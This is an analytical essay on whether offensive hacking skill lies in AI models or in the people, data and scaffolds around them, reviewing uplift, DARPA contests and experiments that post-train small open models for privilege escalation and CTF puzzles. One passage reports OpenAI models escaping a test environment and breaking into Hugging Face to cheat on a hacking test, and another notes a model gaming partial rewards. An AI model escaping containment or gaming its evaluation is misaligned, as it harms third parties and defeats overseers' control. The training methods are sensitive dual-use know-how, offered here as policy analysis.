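# Is hacking skill in the AI model, or in the people and data that train it? The evidence, and what it means for restricting models

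## What does it mean to say that hacking skill lies in people and data, not models?

An offensive cyber operation is an attack on a computer system, from the first survey of the target through break-in to theft or damage. For most of the internet's history, such attacks needed skilled people, or at least tools that skilled people had written. The strongest large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and carry an attack through several steps with little direction. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws for general release, and the other large American developers have also tried to keep such abilities from ordinary users.

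Whether these limits slow attackers down depends on where hacking skill lies. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argued in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that attempts at control are futile, because smaller, cheaper models equal the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) once engineers surround them with better software. Others make the same case with different emphases, and each version needs different evidence. Knowing what an attacker has to do, and how a model becomes able to do it, helps tell the versions apart.

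### The stages of an attack

The attacker first finds a target by working out which organisations hold something worth stealing, what software they expose to the internet and who works there. This depends more on patience, some knowledge of the victim's business and often a foreign language than on technical brilliance.

Then the attacker needs a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that they can use. Finding a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, means reading a great deal of code or probing a running program, and noticing behaviour that its designers never intended. This can take months of expert research, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Many attackers instead use a published flaw that the victim has not fixed, or trick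 an employee into handing over a password. Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the cyber abilities of frontier models and has since co-founded a security company, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* that such trickery accounts for at least a plurality of first break-ins.

To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a series of steps that turns the flaw into unauthorised access or control. Writing one takes detailed knowledge of how the program handles memory, permissions and input, and a way around any protections its maker has added. Small errors usually make the exploit fail.

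Once inside, the attacker often controls one unimportant machine. To move through the network to the machines that matter, they need a systems administrator's knowledge and the ability to stay unnoticed and change plans when blocked. To steal the data, they need the judgement to recognise which of a million files are valuable, and they have to get those files out without setting off an alarm.

Few attackers do all of this themselves. Saxe described a criminal industry in which some groups write the malicious software, others specialise in gaining a foothold and sell that access, and the buyers take over the rest of the network. Attackers have been able to buy skill at a single stage for years. Rodriguez and colleagues look for AI's effect at the bottlenecks, the stages that demand substantial time, effort or knowledge from the attacker, because help with an easy stage changes little. They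 drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and found attempts at every stage, from researching a target's staff to sorting through stolen documents.

### How developers build a model and attackers use it

Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing and code. The internet contains manuals, bug reports and published accounts of past attacks, so a model can learn from human hacking expertise before anyone tries to teach it to hack.

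Post-training is further training of an existing model to give it particular skills or behaviour. In one form, the model imitates trajectories, which are step-by-step records of attempts at a task. These may come from human experts or from a stronger model, called the teacher model. In another form, reinforcement learning, the model has no examples to copy. Saxe explains that the developer sets thousands of copies of the model to work on a set of tasks, checks which copies succeeded, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour that led to success more likely. The cycle repeats for weeks, sometimes months. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* calls reinforcement learning today's most important training paradigm.

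Hacking suits reinforcement learning because success is easy to check. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained hacking exercise, the solver has to retrieve a hidden string, which a simple program can check. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this ease of checking as one reason cyber threats have materialised faster than biological ones. People still have to choose the tasks, build the practice systems and write the checks, and an expert will do that better than an amateur.

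The trained model takes in text and produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks the results (Schneier calls it the harness). Rodriguez and colleagues used a simple scaffold. It gave the model a description of the challenge, ran the single command the model proposed, returned the output, and repeated this up to thirty times. More elaborate scaffolds coordinate several models and give them specialist programs to use. The operator picks the goal, supplies information about the target and decides which results to trust.

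The operator's options also depend on how the developer distributes the model. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor them and cut off their access. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model's parameters, and no one can recall them.

Expertise can enter through the pretraining text, the post-training tasks and trajectories, the scaffold, or the person operating the model. Skill that enters through training stays in the parameters, where anyone who holds them can use it without the people who supplied it, while an operator's skill is lost when the operator leaves. A model's skill may therefore have come from people and data and still be in the model now. For a decision about restrictions, the skill's origin matters mainly because it affects how easily someone else could reproduce it.

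### Three readings of the claim

The oldest version of the claim is that experts can build attack skill into ordinary software, which other people then run. In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier distinguishes skill (knowing how to do something) from ability (being able to get it done). In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but the group's members did understand the machines they talked about. The "script kiddies" of the same era ran tools that others had written, without that understanding, and as the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier treats AI as a much faster continuation of that trend.

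A program with no language model inside would confirm this software reading if people who could not find and exploit flaws themselves could use it to do so in systems its authors had never examined. Software that stalls whenever a target differs from what its authors foresaw, and so needs an expert on hand, would be evidence against it. A tool that works only on known flaws falls in between, because it gives its users an ability that shrinks as victims install fixes. Even full confirmation would show only that attackers can do a good deal without AI, not how much more they can do with it.

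A stronger version of the claim is that experts can bring an open-weight model up to frontier level with the right data and scaffold. Schneier asserts this in his August essay and mentions the security company AISLE, which holds that the system matters more than the model. Saxe expects governments to try training, and imagines a state spending a hundred million or a billion dollars to post-train an open-weight model for attack. This forecast is about rich states and does not imply that a criminal gang could do the same.

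OpenAI tried something similar on its own open-weight model before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how researchers collected training data from the relevant fields, trained the model to use tools such as a browser and a command line, and added scaffolding that, for example, picks the best of several attempts. The resulting model performed worse overall on OpenAI's internal evaluations than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. This is weak evidence against the open-model reading. Both models are now old, and OpenAI had an interest in concluding that release was safe. One team's failure also doesn't show much about what another team could do with better data, so even several failures would be weaker evidence than one clear success.

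That success would count only under certain conditions, however. The tasks must be new to both models, or the cheaper one may have memorised them. The budgets must be comparable. If the experiment gives the cheap model an elaborate scaffold and the frontier model a bare one, it shows whether the cheap route is good enough for an attacker, but not whether the models are equals, because the frontier model might have gained just as much from the same scaffold. And if the trajectories came from a frontier model acting as teacher, the experts have copied the skill more than supplied it, so controlling access to the teacher could still matter.

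The most cautious version of the claim is that hacking capability comes from the model, data, system and operator together. CSIS reports that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues against restriction partly on the ground that frontier models are "only one ingredient" of a working defence. Researchers could test this version by swapping one component at a time while holding the others fixed. It holds if a better scaffold helps some models a lot and others hardly at all, or if an expert gets far more than a novice from the same system. It fails if one component accounts for nearly all the variation.

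One incident suggests that the model's share of the skill can be very large. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, during a test of their hacking abilities, had escaped from the test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. Nobody had asked for that attack, and Schneier thinks the scaffold was almost certainly a simple one. In the podcast episode *Between Two Nerds* (2026), the security analyst Tom Uren and The Grugq, a pseudonymous independent researcher, pointed out that people had set up OpenAI's network and had failed to isolate the test environment completely. That is true, and it explains how the opportunity arose, but the skill used to exploit it was still in the models.

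Their argument is stronger when it comes to states. Uren thinks some countries are cyber powers because they have the political will to put a lot of people to work on cyber operations, as with North Korea, a poor country that invested in hackers and now carries out very sophisticated thefts. The two think it would still do so without AI, only more slowly or less often. They make an exception for mass fraud, where a machine that persuades a small fraction of a very large number of people is good enough. By contrast, Saxe suggests that second- and third-tier state programmes may gain the most, since they could use agents instead of training operators over a decade. Uren's own newsletter gives that some support. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) says that open-weight models speed up the work of expert users, but also describes a hacker of questionable skill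 who broke into at least 14 companies while closed models filled the gaps in his knowledge. People and money may well determine which states can sustain a campaign for years, but a model may still substitute for technical skill in a single break-in.

Restricting the model can still hinder attackers even if hacking skill is a joint product of the model and other components. How much it hinders them depends on whether those components can make up for a weaker model. If a good scaffold and a skilled operator can substitute for the last increment of model quality, the restriction has little effect. If they only multiply what the model contributes, the effect is larger, and it is largest for the best-organised attackers.

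The question of where hacking skill lies often gets confused with an older argument about safety. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote, in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, that whether a use of AI is safe depends mostly on context that the model lacks. A phishing email, sent to trick its reader into opening a malicious link, can be an ordinary email in itself. The harm comes from the linked page, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners, and that a new model should be judged by the risk it adds to what already exists. They allowed exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepted many of their points but argued that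 some safety measures do make sense at the level of the model. This dispute is about whether a model can tell good uses from bad. A model may be unable to do that and still contain the hacking skill, so the 2024 argument doesn't directly support any of the three readings, though its idea of added risk remains useful here.

### Uplift, and why a test score does not measure it

The usual name for that added risk, seen from the attacker's side, is uplift. In its simplest form it is a difference between two chances of success:

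uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the next best means)

The second term, the next best means, matters most. It is whatever the attacker would actually use if they couldn't get the model, such as a public tool, a hired specialist, an older model, or an open-weight one.

Suppose an attack has five stages and succeeds only if every stage does. With invented numbers, a skilled attacker has a 90% chance at each of four stages but only 10% at writing the exploit. An open-weight model would raise that last chance to 50%, and a restricted frontier model to 60%. A weaker attacker has a 50% chance at each of the other four stages, and the models help with the exploit in the same way. Multiplying the five chances gives the overall chance of success:

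| Attacker | No model | Open-weight model | Restricted model | Uplift of the restricted model over the open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (90% at the other stages) | 6.6% | 32.8% | 39.4% | 6.6 points |
| Weaker (50% at the other stages) | 0.6% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 0.6 points |

The restricted model raises the skilled attacker's chance of success by almost 33 points compared with having no model, but by fewer than 7 compared with using the open-weight model. Restricting it would prevent only the smaller gain. The result would be different if the model helped at every stage. A model that raised the success rate at all five stages to 60% would increase the weaker attacker's overall chance of success from 0.6% to about 8%.

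A full definition of uplift also counts a reduction in the effort an attack takes, not only a rise in its chance of success. An expert who would get in either way, but who now needs four hours instead of forty, is no more likely to succeed against any one target but can attack ten times as many in the same time. Rodriguez and colleagues call the higher chance of success capability uplift and the increase in the number of attacks throughput uplift.

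A benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks, provides at most one input to this calculation. In the example, the two models would score 60% and 50% on a test of exploit writing, but that ten-point gap is worth ten times as much to one attacker as to the other. The score doesn't measure who is attacking or what else they have. An overall score can also hide the bottleneck. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, it solved 11 of 50 challenges, but its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and related skills and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities.

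*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) describes two more gaps between benchmark scores and real-world risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda both work at Cisco, which sells security products. A score can understate what a model can do, because an attacker might build a better scaffold than the one used in the benchmark. It can also overstate the danger, because attackers may have no use for the skill being tested. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared. Writing the emails was probably never the hard part of phishing, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the tools.

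High benchmark scores are still a fair warning about what models can do. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmark results and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. But measuring how much an attacker gains from a model requires comparing it with the attacker's next best means.

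## How was attack skill built into software before language models?

The script kiddies Schneier describes ran ready-made attacks on known flaws. Researchers later wrote programs that looked for new flaws without human help. These programs are a better test of whether experts can build attack skill into ordinary software.

### Packaged exploits

The best-known package is Metasploit, a free toolkit that the American security researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003. Each exploit is a module. The user typically picks one that matches the software on the target, enters the target's network address, and chooses what code should run there if the attack works. The module's author has already done the expert work. Security teams use Metasploit to test their own networks, and criminals can download it too.

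The toolkit gives an unskilled person an expert's ability at one stage of an attack, but only while experts keep adding modules for flaws that victims haven't yet fixed. To avoid depending on new modules, an attacker needs software that finds unpublished flaws.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

The simplest way to find flaws automatically is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs and waiting for it to crash. A modern fuzzer starts from a few valid files or messages, changes some bytes at random, and runs the program on the result. It records which parts of the code ran, and if an altered input reaches new code, it keeps that input and alters it again, so the search reaches deeper into the program. A crash often means that the program has read or written memory it shouldn't have, and an attacker can sometimes use such an error to take control of the machine.

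Random changes to an input are a poor way to satisfy exact conditions. Suppose a program reads a number x, which can take about four billion values, and continues only if 3x + 7 = 52. A fuzzer may try a great many values before it hits 15. Symbolic execution handles this case easily. It treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and collects the conditions along one path through the program. A solver then works out an input that satisfies them all. This method struggles when a program has too many paths. Thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row give more than a billion paths, and a loop can make the number infinite.

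Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, used symbolic execution to go from a flaw to a working exploit. They wrote the task as a single formula:

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

Here ε is the input. The first condition holds if ε makes the program perform an unsafe memory operation, and the second holds if the program then runs the attacker's code. The system searched the source code for a path that met the first condition and ran the compiled program to find its memory layout. It then added the second condition, used the solver to look for an input that met both, and tested it. To keep the search manageable, the system skipped inputs unlikely to lead to an exploit, such as those too short to overflow any buffer.

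The system produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source projects, two of them for previously unknown flaws. Avgerinos and colleagues concluded that it was wrong to assume untrained attackers would struggle to find and exploit new flaws. That was a large conclusion, because their system needed the target's source code and they did not try to get past the common defences that shuffle a program's memory or stop it from running data as code. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, described a follow-up system, Mayhem, that did not need source code, but the defences were harder to deal with. Sean Heelan, who had built a similar solver-based system in 2009, says in the notes to a later thesis, *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, that the approach works on weakly protected targets such as cheap internet-connected devices. He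 does not consider it a reasonable way to exploit real-world software in general.

Mayhem could at least work at scale. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) reports running it on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs, at 28 cents each, and produced 250 exploits that opened a command line on the machine, at $21 each. Fewer than 2% of the bugs led to such an exploit. Brumley has a commercial interest in these results, because he co-founded and runs the company that develops Mayhem.

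### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between machines working without human help. DARPA sent the seven finalist systems a series of compiled programs. Each system had to find the flaws, write exploits that proved them, and patch the programs. A system scored if its exploits worked against the other teams' copies. DARPA also checked whether its patches were secure, kept the program working and didn't slow it down. The contest ran for more than 95 rounds, and DARPA gave each team's patches to its rivals, who could attack or copy them in the next round.

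The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. According to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), they communicated only through text and could use only seven system calls (requests to the operating system, for instance to read input). Linux has several hundred. DARPA did not limit the programs' complexity, and they ranged from text-based games to web servers.

Mayhem won the $2 million first prize even though it crashed more than halfway through the contest, as Zurier reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (2016). By then it combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Brumley says fuzzing found 67% of its bugs and symbolic execution 33%, but that this split understates the contribution of symbolic execution, which often led the fuzzer to a promising part of the code.

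Mayhem then entered the annual contest for human teams at the DEF CON hacker convention and finished last of 15. It scored 72,047, about 2% behind the team above it, while the winners scored 113,555, according to LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the event. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for much of the contest. However, LegitBS had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format that year, so the contest used the kind of programs Mayhem's makers had designed it for.

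Brumley also mentored the winning human team, so he could compare it with Mayhem. At one point the team suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem found a way in a fraction of a second. People were better at guessing where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack. Mayhem looked only for the kinds of flaw its makers had programmed it to find.

A fuzzer that watches for crashes misses many flaws attackers use. For example, a shop's website might show any customer's invoice to anyone who changes the number in the web address. The program never crashes, so the fuzzer reports nothing. A person can notice the problem because they know that invoices are private.

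The contest also covered only part of an attack. Each target was a separate program, with no network to cross and no stolen files to sort through. Mayhem's result therefore doesn't show whether software could use a break-in on one machine to break into the next. The team behind the third-placed system soon used it to assist human players at DEF CON, according to *Mechanical Phish* (2018).

### The AI Cyber Challenge

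DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and let teams combine these tools with language models. Its targets were real open-source projects written in C and Java, in which the organisers had planted flaws. The seven finalist systems ran without human help for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

Together, the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, under different rules, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25. Zhang and colleagues include organisers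 of the competition and members of three finalist teams, and the winning team helped fund their study.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average cost of $152 per task, where a task is one successful output, so a proof that a flaw exists, a patch for it and a report linking the two count separately. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent $103,300 in the final and found 43 flaws, or about $2,400 per flaw, including patching. That excludes the cost of building the system. Team Atlanta's own report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), has 46 authors, and each team received $100,000 of computing and $150,000 of language-model credits for development.

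The figures that Kim and colleagues give for each team show how little the number of flaws found depended on spending on language models:

| Team | Flaws found | Spent on language models | Total spent | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 153.7 |
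| Shellphish | 28 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | $700 | $7,800 | 9.6 |

The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used language models only for minor jobs such as writing starting inputs. It found almost as many flaws as the winner while spending a small fraction as much on language models. It finished sixth because a software bug made it lose most of its points for patches, which counted for more than flaws in the scoring.

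Team Atlanta reported a similar pattern in its own results. The ordinary fuzzer supplied with each project produced 49% of the 118 inputs that the contest accepted as proof of a flaw. Two modules built around language models produced 7% and 6%, and a third produced none. Kim and colleagues warn that these shares count only the component that made the final discovery. As with Mayhem, one component often helped another reach the code where it then found the flaw.

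Zhang and colleagues tested fuzzing in a laboratory without a language model, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow strict rules and many flaws slow a program down instead of corrupting its memory. The finalists' systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this to the language models, which could read the code, work out what input format it required and write an input that passed its checks. In 15 of the 22 cases, the organisers had shown the systems which lines of code had recently changed, which was a large hint about where to look.

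Nobody has rerun the systems with one component removed at a time, so we don't know exactly how much the language models contributed. Reliability mattered at least as much to the final ranking. Three systems broke down partway through, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that simple methods, run reliably, would have placed in the top three. They also say the runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits (2025), deliberately avoided the most advanced reasoning models because its engineers believed mid-tier models were enough once experts had broken the problem into small steps. That supports the view that the system can matter more than the model, at least for the models of mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to let teams build simpler systems, which would shift more of the work back to the model.

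These results cover less of an attacker's work than they seem to. To prove a flaw, a system only had to make the program crash or misbehave, whereas the 2016 contest required exploits. The organisers also supplied the harnesses, the small programs that feed test inputs into the software, and did not score five projects that lacked them.

### How much skill the software held

Mayhem's run through Debian is the strongest support for the idea that experts can build attack skill into ordinary software. It found flaws and wrote exploits for programs that had not been chosen for the purpose, at a price almost anyone could pay. But its makers were operating it. None of these projects tested what novices could do with the software, so the evidence that the software contained the skill is stronger than the evidence that an unskilled attacker could use it.

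There is also evidence that such software needs experts to get it working. When Team Atlanta tried SymCC, a published tool for symbolic execution, on 411 open-source C and C++ projects, it failed to compile 161 of them. After the team's engineers fixed the tool, it failed on only two. An attacker without such engineers would have been stuck on more than a third of the projects. Language models are starting to do some of this engineering. The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had AI write more than 90% of its system's code and still came fourth.

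The claim therefore holds best for finding memory errors in C programs, where an attacker who loses access to a frontier model can still use a free fuzzer. A fair estimate of the model's uplift there would count only the flaws a fuzzer would have missed. Software without a language model is a much weaker substitute for finding flaws that cause no crash, and these contests offer no evidence that it can continue an attack through a network after the first break-in.

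## Can experts train a small model to attack?

The programs in DARPA's contests contained considerable skill, but engineers had to get them working, and each target was a single piece of software. Experts can also pass on their knowledge by training a small language model. A model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up about 8 gigabytes and runs on a consumer graphics card. Since 2025, several academic teams have post-trained small open-weight models on hacking tasks, and OpenAI has tried the same with a larger one. The gains were biggest on narrow tasks, and much of the skill came from bigger models.

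### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitating successful trajectories teaches a model what a competent attempt looks like, including basics such as how to format commands for the scaffold. But the examples cover only situations the teacher got into, so when the model makes a mistake the teacher never made, it has no example of how to recover.

In reinforcement learning the model practises on its own attempts, mistakes included. A common version has the model try the same task several times, and compares each attempt with the group's average:

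advantage of an attempt = its score − the group's average score

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a success scoring 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so trainers often start with imitation to get a model that succeeds at least occasionally. Giving partial marks does not always solve the problem. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, found that on hard puzzles their model earned the marks for correct formatting but stopped trying to find the answer.

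Hacking suits this method because success is usually easy to check, though some parts of an attack are harder to score. For example, no simple check can show whether a stolen document is valuable or whether a defender has noticed the intruder. Hacking also suits this method because attackers can make enough money to justify a lot of practice, as Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*.

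Practice also requires a target that the trainer can reset. An attacker can restart a copy of a program on their own machine as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. This matters for reading the results too, because many studies count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

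1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Failed attempts are fine when the model is searching a downloaded program for flaws, but on a live network they may alert the defenders before one succeeds.

### The TU Wien study

In the most carefully controlled of these experiments, Normann, Happe and colleagues at the Vienna University of Technology trained Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to perform privilege escalation on Linux (*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, 2026). An attacker doing this already has access to a machine as an ordinary user and tries to gain administrator rights, for instance by finding a password left in a file. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) reports that small open-weight models had done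 poorly at this task even with human guidance.

The team wrote software that generated practice machines with ten kinds of weakness, varying details such as passwords and file names. The small model first imitated 2,000 successful attempts by a teacher, the much larger open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and was then trained by reinforcement learning on practice machines. To check success, the environment placed a random secret in a file that only the administrator could read.

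The team ran the final test on an existing benchmark of 12 scenarios and kept its passwords, file names and other specifics out of the training. Each model attempted each scenario ten times, with up to 20 rounds per attempt. A round was one response from the model plus the commands it ran.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 40.8% | $0.0041 |
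| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 79.2% | $0.0027 |
| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning | 93.3% | $0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without this training | 80.8% | about $0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 99.2% | $0.0047 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.1759 |

Cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so it includes the cost of failed attempts. By this measure, the trained model cost about one eighty-third as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. When each attempt was limited to five rounds, it also succeeded more often than Opus, 78.3% to 66.7%. An earlier study, which used different limits, found that a professional tester solved about 75% of the same scenarios, at roughly five minutes each. Unlike the small language model, conventional software mostly failed at this task. Traditional tools solved 8–25% of the scenarios in the earlier study, and when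 Normann and colleagues ran ChainReactor, a planning program with no language model, it found a plan for one scenario out of 12.

The cost comparison with Opus makes the training look more valuable than it was, because the teacher, with no special training by the team, was almost as reliable as Opus at about one thirty-seventh of the cost. The team reports that computing for the final training runs cost $121. A user who would otherwise pay for Opus would recover that after roughly 700 successes, but one who would otherwise pay for the teacher would need about 47,000. The $121 excludes the cost of collecting trajectories, tuning and discarded experiments, and the salaries of the people who did the design work.

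The training did fit the skill into a much smaller model. The teacher's parameters take up about 160 gigabytes, twenty times as much as the trained model's. The smaller size helps little if an attacker can rent a large server, but it helps more if they want to run everything on a single cheap machine.

### The family the model had not practised

The trained model failed in eight of its 120 attempts, all of them among its ten attempts at one scenario. That scenario involved Docker, software that runs programs in isolated compartments called containers, and belonged to the one family of weaknesses that the team had deliberately kept out of the training. In the failed attempts, the model recognised the weakness and usually became administrator inside a container, but couldn't then take control of the machine itself.

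Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model from Google, solved the same scenario ten times out of ten without the team's training. Normann and colleagues think the small model probably learned too little about Docker in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning tends to strengthen what a model can already do. If so, this kind of training makes a small model reliable at things it has partly learned, but doesn't fill the gaps in its knowledge.

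The headline score therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. The model solved 11 scenarios 100% of the time and one, from a family it hadn't practised, 20% of the time, for an average of 93.3%. If six of the 12 had come from unpractised families and the model had solved each of those 20% of the time, it would have scored 60%. There was only one such family, so we don't know whether 20% is typical. One other scenario had no direct counterpart in the training, and the model solved it every time, but so did the untrained version.

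As reinforcement learning went on, the model's success rate stayed high on the practice machines but fell on unfamiliar ones. In a version of the training that gave extra reward for finishing in fewer rounds, success on unfamiliar machines fell from 90% to 75%. The model trained this way often tried familiar attacks before it had seen any sign that they would work. The final test was also easier than attacking a real network, because every machine in it had a weakness to find. It therefore couldn't penalise a model that would spend hours on a well-secured machine or wrongly report a flaw in one.

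For an attacker, such a model is something like a more flexible Metasploit. It can handle passwords, file names and even vulnerable programs that were absent from its training, where a fixed exploit may fail. But an expert still has to anticipate the kind of weakness and build practice machines for it. Normann and colleagues suggest training a separate small add-on for each new task, with all the add-ons sharing one copy of the model. A wide collection of narrow skills would then take little storage space, though each skill would still need its own preparation.

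### Models trained on hacking puzzles

Other teams trained models on CTF puzzles, which cover a wider range of problems. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), at Monash University and Amazon's cloud business, built software that turned 658 puzzles from a public Arizona State University teaching archive into working practice environments. Two large open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, solved 274 of the puzzles between them. The researchers kept 486 of the resulting trajectories and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them. The success rate rose by up to 9.9 percentage points across three benchmarks, and the best model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 31.9%.

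The same team's *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used no practice environments. The team gathered 6,188 published write-ups in which competitors explained how they had solved a puzzle. It then had DeepSeek-V3 simulate both the hacker and the computer being used, with the write-up as a guide to how the computer should respond. This produced 9,464 simulated trajectories. Training the 32-billion-parameter model to imitate them raised its average from 22.0% to 33.4%, only slightly better than CTF-Dojo's result with about a twentieth as many verified trajectories.

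Most of that average came from easy puzzles:

| Benchmark level | Puzzles | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% |
| University | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |

The trained model solved about 108 puzzles, about 75 of them at high-school level. It solved seven at professional level, up from two before training.

Some of the improvement probably came from learning how to carry out the task rather than from gaining hacking knowledge. In Cyber-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained as a programming assistant went from 0% to 46.2% on the high-school puzzles. It probably already knew something that would help with at least one beginner's puzzle, so the initial 0% more likely reflects an inability to work in the scaffold. The TU Wien results also support this explanation. When Normann and colleagues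 cut the instructions to a minimum, the untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7%, while the fully trained model's stayed at about 90%, because part of what it had learned was how to approach the task without being told.

Reinforcement learning on puzzles had more lopsided results. Muzsai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta on thousands of generated code-breaking puzzles. The share of test puzzles it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 10% (35% according to the paper's introduction) to 88%. But the trained model solved only 24% of them in five or more of the eight attempts, so it was far from reliable. On picoCTF, a broader collection of 120 puzzles, it solved just 8%, and versions trained with hints reached 18%. These low scores suggest that the training transferred very poorly, though the agent's tools also lowered them, because 95 of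 the 120 puzzles came with files it couldn't handle well.

Two more studies show how easily the choice of test or scaffold can inflate the apparent effect of training. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) reports that a trained 14-billion-parameter model beat every commercial model tested at predicting the next move in an attack. Its score rose from 0.39 to 0.73, but the score measures how closely the model's text resembled a reference answer, and no attack had to work. *xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) combined a trained 32-billion-parameter model with a team of specialised agents and partial information about the target, and completed 79.17% of the sub-tasks in its tests. Because the study combined all three changes, that figure can't be credited to the training alone.

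In 2025 the best puzzle-trained models arguably matched some commercial systems. Cyber-Zero's largest model performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Leading models have improved a lot since then. In *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, with standard defences switched off and two hours per task. In *Cochise* (2026), two leading models with a minimal scaffold each took over an entire test network of Windows machines in three runs out of five. Solving a third of a set of mostly school and university puzzles is now a modest result. Trainers have also moved on to harder material. *Mastermind* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software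 projects, and gives the model credit for partial progress.

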